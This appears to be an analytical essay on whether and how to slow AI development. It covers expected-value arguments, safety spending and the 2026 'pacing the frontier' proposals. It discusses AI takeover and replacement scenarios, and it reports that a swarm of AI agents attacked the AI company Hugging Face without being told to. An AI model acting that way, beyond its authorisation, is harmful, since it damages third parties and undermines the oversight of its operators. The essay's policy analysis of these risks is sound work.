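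This accusation is fair to some defenders of delay but not all. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that they don't much care whether our descendants have two eyes or five. They want the future to contain beings who care about one another and live full lives, and they doubt that a superintelligence would bring about such a future. Denkenberger likewise says that the humanity he wants in control need not be biological. People who prefer a human-run future because they expect better lives in it are not discriminating by species, although their expectation may be wrong.

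We could test for the bias that Barnett describes by asking people whether they would still object to AI systems inheriting the future if they knew that those systems would live just as well as people. Many would, and they might compare this to loving their own children more than other people's. They can still add up all the human lives that extinction would prevent. But Bostrom's argument was meant to persuade anyone who counts everybody's welfare equally, and it no longer does so if the sum leaves out the AI systems.

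### Would delay only postpone the handover?

Even if AI systems would make worse use of the future, Barnett doubts that delay would help. In his reply to Denkenberger, he argues that preventing a takeover now might extend human control over Earth for only a very short time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agrees that people will probably lose control eventually, but he says the stakes would be astronomical even if the probability of losing it were 99.9999999%.

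That number is too extreme for his purpose. It leaves one chance in a billion that human control lasts. If the future lasts a billion years, that chance is worth one year on average, the same amount that a one-year delay loses. So the delay would break even only if it were certain to prevent a takeover. His argument is much stronger at 99%.

A simple formula combines these considerations. Let Δ be the amount by which delay cuts the probability of a takeover, k the chance that people who avoid a takeover now stay in control for good, and L the length of the future in years. From an impersonal point of view, a delay of d years is worthwhile, roughly, if

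Δ × k × (1 − r) × L > d

Suppose the future lasts a million years, an AI-run future is 90% as good as a human-run one, and people have only a 1% chance of keeping control. Even under these assumptions, which strongly favor Barnett's position, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would be worth a ten-year delay. If the future lasts only 700 years, as Cowen guessed, the same cut would be worth a delay of less than three days.

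Human control could last for a long time if people used AI to protect it. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a government might train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it command of the police and military robots. The government would store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed the same rules. Other technologies could remove common causes of political change. Rulers might stop ageing, parents might choose their children's values, and settlers might find it easy to defend a star system against any attacker. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for 40 more.

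Past rulers' failure to make their values permanent is weaker evidence against lasting control than it first seems, because those rulers died and couldn't choose what their successors would believe. MacAskill's argument is still speculative, since nobody has built an institution like this or knows whether an AI would keep following its instructions for a million years, but the example above required only a 1% chance.

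Permanent institutions could be very bad, however, and a delay could help the wrong people create them. The extra time could do lasting good if developers use it to learn how to control AI, or lasting harm if a dictator uses it to catch up. Barnett is right to ask defenders of delay which of these they expect. But he asks them to establish an effect that is both permanent and predictable. If the future is long enough, they only need to show that the effect has some chance of being permanent and is good on average.

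### Can the distant future guide a choice made now?

Barnett's scepticism about prediction is reasonable for most policies, but some long-run predictions are easier than others. In a comment on Barnett's post, Charlie Guthmann imagines going back five million years and guessing how humans would affect chimpanzees. He couldn't have predicted the details, but he might have predicted that humans would dominate and, with less confidence, that the number of chimpanzees would fall. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about politics in the year 10,000 can still predict that no humans will be alive then if humanity dies out this century.

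It is harder to predict whether an AI-run future would be better or worse than a human-run one. MacAskill concedes in the same essay that this judgement is unavoidable. If comparing civilisations is hopeless, there is no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover, only the risk that it would kill people alive today. He agrees with Barnett to this extent. But he sees no good reason to be confident about this comparison while refusing to compare, for example, a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

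Scepticism about predicting the distant future also doesn't help the growth case for longtermism, because Cowen's argument depends on effects that build up over centuries. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country only about a third richer after 30 years, so someone who refuses to look further ahead has to give up most of the gain. Barnett's position is consistent, because he bases his case for speed on benefits to people alive today. But Cowen can't dismiss forecasts of doom on the grounds that the distant future is unknowable and still rely on the benefits of growth two centuries from now, unless he can explain why growth is much easier to predict.

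Rapid growth might even make Barnett's near-term benefits hard to predict. Grilo suggests that how far ahead people can predict depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass. If economic growth became ten times as fast, he would expect people to foresee only the next few years instead of the next few decades. By that standard, a cure for ageing ten years after explosive growth began would be as uncertain as events a century away are now.

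Guthmann similarly objects that Barnett can't be clueless about the harms of AI and sure of its benefits. New drugs take at least seven years to win approval, by his recollection, and many people ignore existing health advice, such as not smoking. Barnett could answer that a rough estimate of medical progress is still far better than any estimate about the next billion years. That is true, but the chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades is also a near-term forecast, so it belongs in the same comparison.

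### One year for ten points, or ten years for one

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during that decade.

His figure is too high. At Bostrom's 62 million deaths a year, about 620 million people would die in a decade from all causes, including accidents and violence that better medicine might not prevent. Annual deaths will rise as populations age, but they would have to average 100 million to reach a billion in a decade.

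The table compares the two delays. The first two rows show deaths among a population of eight billion, and the others show years of a million-year future. The last row uses the earlier assumptions that an AI-run future is 90% as good as a human-run one and that people have a 1% chance of keeping control.

| | One year for ten points | Ten years for one point |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes during the delay | 62 million | 620 million |
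| Expected deaths that the lower risk prevents | 800 million | 80 million |
| Years of the future lost by waiting | 1 | 10 |
| Expected years gained if extinction leaves nothing of value | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected years gained if AI systems take over | 100 | 10 |

For someone with a person-affecting view, the one-year delay is clearly worthwhile, as Barnett says. His verdict on the ten-year delay depends on how many of the 620 million deaths AI would have prevented. The delay would lose nearly eight times as many lives as it saved if AI would have prevented all of them, but it would save lives overall if AI would have prevented fewer than about 13%.

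Counting deaths rather than years of life lost makes sense if AI cures ageing, as Barnett hopes, because an 80-year-old who died waiting for the cure would lose about as many years as a 20-year-old. If the medical gains were smaller, the people who died waiting would mostly be old and would each lose far fewer years than the average victim of extinction, so the comparison would favour delay more.

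From an impersonal point of view, both delays are easily worthwhile if extinction leaves nothing of value. If AI systems take over instead, the ten-year delay only breaks even under the assumptions in the last row. It isn't worthwhile if AI systems would do any better than the row assumes, or if people have less than a 1% chance of keeping control. So Barnett's argument about replacement can change the impersonal answer, but only when he combines it with the claim that people will almost certainly lose control.

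His two examples are also far apart. Each year of waiting adds ten points of safety in one and 0.1 points in the other. If we count only deaths and assume AI could prevent all of them, waiting breaks even at about 0.8 points a year. If AI could prevent a quarter of them, it breaks even at about 0.2.

Barnett doubts that delay would achieve even that much. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that technologies such as aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia become safer when many people use them and engineers fix what goes wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that he saw no empirical basis for thinking the good behaviour of current models was a deception. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because each crash killed only a small share of people, whereas an AI failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to fix the next version. Another commenter, titotal, agrees that people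 learn to live with a technology as it spreads, but notes that this is harder when change is very fast. If Barnett is right about how safety improves, that is a good argument for releasing AI in small steps, but it gives little support for speeding those steps up.

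## Can risky AI be slowed while most growth continues?

Most of the calculations so far treat all of AI's effects as arriving together, either on time or a year late. Governments and companies can instead speed up protective technology, spend more on safety research, or slow the step they fear most while firms keep using existing models. If any of these removes much of the danger and little of the growth, a follower of Cowen could readily accept it.

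### Protection first

Bostrom named the selective approach differential technological development in a 2002 article on existential risks. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them are certain to arrive. Suppose criminals can engineer deadly viruses from 2030, a reliable defence arrives in 2034, and the risk of catastrophe in between is 0.5% a year. Bringing the defence forward to 2032 removes about one percentage point of risk without delaying any technology.

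Jonas Sandbrink and several colleagues developed the idea in 2022. They considered technologies that make a risky invention safer or replace it, as well as ones that defend against it. For example, a laboratory that works with viruses could install better seals or switch to a method that needs no live virus.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a version of this idea for technology enthusiasts in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He favours inventions that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and software that is hard to hack, especially if no central authority has to run them.

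This proposal is the easiest to reconcile with the growth case, because it forbids nothing. It also makes waiting safer. In Binder's model, the 29-year wait in the earlier example would lengthen to about 36 years if better defences halved the other dangers.

But a vaccine doesn't make a superintelligent AI share human goals, and Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that the world might want to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

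In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy's report on science, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies are so intertwined that suppressing the dangerous ones would require ending all progress. He wrote that attempts to keep military science separate from open science worked for perhaps five years. This is a good objection to a permanent ban, but five years would be plenty for someone who wants a delay of one or two.

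Coordination is another obstacle. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* grants that countries may fail to hold back nanotechnology or synthetic biology, but argues that delaying AI by an extra year might still lower total risk, because AI probably carries the largest transition risk of these technologies. The argument doesn't extend to a delay of centuries, because somebody would probably build the other dangerous technologies in that time.

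### Useful because general

Barnett thinks it is hard to separate risky AI from useful AI. A commenter suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and slowing down the language models that cause most of the worry. Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of job. In his view, the breadth that lets an agent run a company's research would also let it cause a catastrophe, so removing the danger would make the agent less useful.

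For example, he points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which needed other industries to exist first, including large plants for liquefying helium. Likewise, he doubts that better medical AI alone would cure cancer or reverse ageing.

He is probably right that narrow tools can't replace general agents. But the scanner example also supports the other side, because today's agents can already help build the factories, laboratories and clinics that medicine still needs. Some uses of a general agent are also more dangerous than others. Even if the same model could do both, a company can let it handle insurance claims and forbid it to design its own successor.

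### How much growth needs new models?

There are no good estimates of how much growth would come from new AI models and how much from wider use of existing ones. One forum commenter guessed that if AI's abilities froze at 2027 levels, growth would still rise well above 5% a year as firms adapted AI to robots. They also expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, even with a pause. Barnett was very sceptical of the growth claim and didn't expect that many robots by 2030 with or without a pause. He added that limits on chips would slow progress in robotics too, because developers use computer simulations to create some of the robots' training data. Neither offered a model to support their view.

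If AI spreads as slowly as electricity and computers did, much of what existing models can do would still be unused at the start of a freeze. Putting it to use could keep growth going, but the gains would eventually run out. Suppose existing models could raise output by a fifth once every firm had learned to use them. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to its earlier rate.

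Under these assumptions, growth during a freeze on new models would be 3.8%, compared with 2% if all of AI's contribution stopped. If new models would have raised growth to 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's range, a one-year freeze would lower later income by 0.7%, compared with 2.5% if all of AI's contribution stopped for that year. If new models would have raised growth to 10%, the losses would be 6.0% and 7.7%. Continuing to use existing models can therefore avoid most of the loss if the freeze delays a modest boom, but little of it if the freeze delays an explosive one.

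Barnett expects explosive growth. He compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, since AI may eventually drive nearly all improvement in living standards. The comparison is apt for a permanent halt, but less so for a one-year pause in which everyone may keep deploying existing AI systems.

### What is safety worth?

Another option is to spend money directly on reducing the risk. Jones's 2025 paper on the subject cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, as is usual in the United States, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending 5% of GDP a year, if the spending eliminated the whole risk.

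It probably wouldn't, so the answer also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the extinction risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, which Jones thinks is a plausible minimum, s is about 1.8%.

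His main case has a 1% risk that materialises after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk (the reducible part), and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the reducible part. The table gives some of his results.

| Case | Share of GDP to spend each year | Share of the reducible risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
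| A year's GDP removes 20% of the reducible risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 87% |
| Only 20% of the risk is reducible | 5.9% | 33% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 87% |

Jones recommends spending less when money achieves very little, because people are better off keeping it, and also when it achieves a great deal, because a smaller amount is enough.

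These shares look far too high by Jones's own valuation of life. In the main case, people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years, or about $134,000 each at the $85,000 of GDP per person he uses. The risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating the cost.

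If both cover ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The shares in the table then apply to risks ten times as high, so the best share is 15.8% for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. The 1.8% from the simple formula becomes the share of one year's GDP to spend over the whole decade. The averages from his simulations should fall too. With an extinction risk from 0% to 2%, he found average spending of 8.1% of GDP, although the best amount was zero in a third of the runs. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats his conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified.

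Large spending can still be right for people who think the risk is large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Smaller programmes are easier to defend. In an October 2025 talk, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, was easy to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would pay for itself by reducing the risk by 0.003 percentage points. In the main case it would reduce the risk by only about 0.001 points, but that case treats the first dollar as barely more effective than the trillionth, whereas real funders can start with the best projects.

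### Money or time

Delaying AI is a far more expensive way to reduce risk than funding a safety programme. On Moll and Imas's forecast, a one-year delay would cost Americans about $19 trillion in income, 190 times as much as a $100 billion programme. If the delay reduced risk by one percentage point, the programme would be better value as long as it reduced risk by more than about 0.005 percentage points.

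Spending more money is therefore the better option while good projects lack staff or computers. It stops helping when the work has to happen in sequence. For example, observing a model through a year of ordinary use takes a year, and doubling a budget doesn't quickly produce experienced researchers.

More research funding can also make delay more worthwhile. If an AI carries a 10% risk and research removes 5% of that risk each year, a year's delay removes half a percentage point. If extra funding raises the rate to 20%, the same delay removes two points. On Moll and Imas's forecast, a delay had to remove about one point to justify the income and health that Americans alive today would lose, so the extra funding would make the delay worthwhile. A longtermist, who may need a reduction of only a hundredth of a point or less to justify delay, would often want both the delay and the funding.

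Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the revenue on safety. A 10% tax would raise $10 billion on every $100 billion of chip sales, and the higher price would slow development a little. But a tax is a poor way to control speed in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026). They assume that a company is scaling up a technology that can't be scaled back, and that the company knows more about the dangers than the regulator does. They also assume that the company is too eager to scale up, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

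The regulator and the company can learn by doing, which risks locking in a dangerous technology, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the safest policy is a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts over time as evidence comes in. This policy guarantees the best worst-case result across everything the company might privately know or want. A company that stays below the cap has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps everyone else. Taxing development below the cap can make the company stop too soon. In the finite version of the model, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon.

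These results also hold if people can fix the dangers over time as well as discover them. But the model has only one company, no foreign rival, and a regulator with the same goals as society.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their case for growth, quoted by Reece (2026), is that realising AI's potential may require "the option to buy time".

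The option to delay AI later can be valuable even when delaying it now isn't. Suppose a year's delay costs $19 trillion and has a 10% chance of removing three points of risk, worth $114 trillion to Americans at the earlier rate of $38 trillion a point, and a 90% chance of removing none. Delaying now would lose $7.6 trillion on average. Delaying only if evidence shows that it would remove the risk would gain an average of $9.5 trillion, minus the cost of building the tools.

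In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate growth. But AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Because researchers can now learn this from today's models, he thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk".

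He doesn't say by how much, or what the extra time would cost. On his own forecast of at least 10% growth, a one-year delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 1.5 percentage points to make up for Americans' lost income, and a two-year delay by about three. He fears, for example, that a future swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but avoiding a $500 billion loss would offset the income lost in only about ten days of delay, even on Moll and Imas's slower forecast.

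Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), is more specific. It proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. No one could use a new frontier model to improve later models until 60 to 90 days had passed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day wait. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

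In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long such rules would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table shows the income lost under his median estimates, assuming that faster growth is delayed by the same amount.

| Proposal | Delay | Income lost if AI brings 4.5% growth | Income lost if AI brings 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
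| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.7% to 1.0% | 2.3% to 3.3% |
| Amodei's extra time | 1 to 2 years | 2.5% to 4.9% | 7.7% to 14.8% |

Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. They assume that the wait applies to every small improvement and that the longer wait begins in January 2027. He thinks the pretraining delay alone postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

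A waiting period before a developer may use a new model to build the next one fits the growth case unusually well, because customers can use the model in the meantime. If a company instead holds back the public release but keeps using the model itself, customers go without it while the company can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic is doing some of both, as it has paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one model.

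Lifland likes waiting periods but wants them longer. He doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown of many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards a 14-day wait per model generation as hopelessly short. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland and Häggström may be right about the danger, but a delay of many years needs its own estimate of lost income and lives.

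Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more practical concern that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. This is partly why Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company.

### Opponents of slowing

A company that slows down alone gives up its lead without doing much for safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI leaders who increasingly expect to need a slowdown but feel that no company can risk slowing down alone. A pause by one company barely affects growth, because customers can buy from a rival, but the rival's dangerous work also continues.

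President Trump rejected the slowdown, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His answer addresses the harm from losing the race but not the chance that the winner loses control. The US government has not been consistent about speed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model after officials assessed its abilities.

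The fear of losing to China is a much stronger objection to long delays than to short ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. On Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait would fit within that lead. An extra year or two would not, unless China also slowed or export controls on chips held it back. Chinese state media have been suspicious of the idea, and Alberto quotes the Global Times calling it an attempt to exclude China from governing AI.

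Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Until he does, it is unclear whether he worries as much about losing growth as about these rivals.

Barnett counts that growth more carefully than Trump does, though he leaves out the distant future. His objection is strongest against a halt to all AI, and he would need different numbers to show that a 90-day wait on self-improvement does more harm than good.

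Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator than about the delay. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would control AI, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep out competitors. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume this problem does not arise. Such rules could also reduce growth more than the waiting period itself. If they cut growth by a tenth of a percentage point for 25 years, income would end up about 2.5% lower, the same loss as from a full year's delay on Moll and Imas's forecast.
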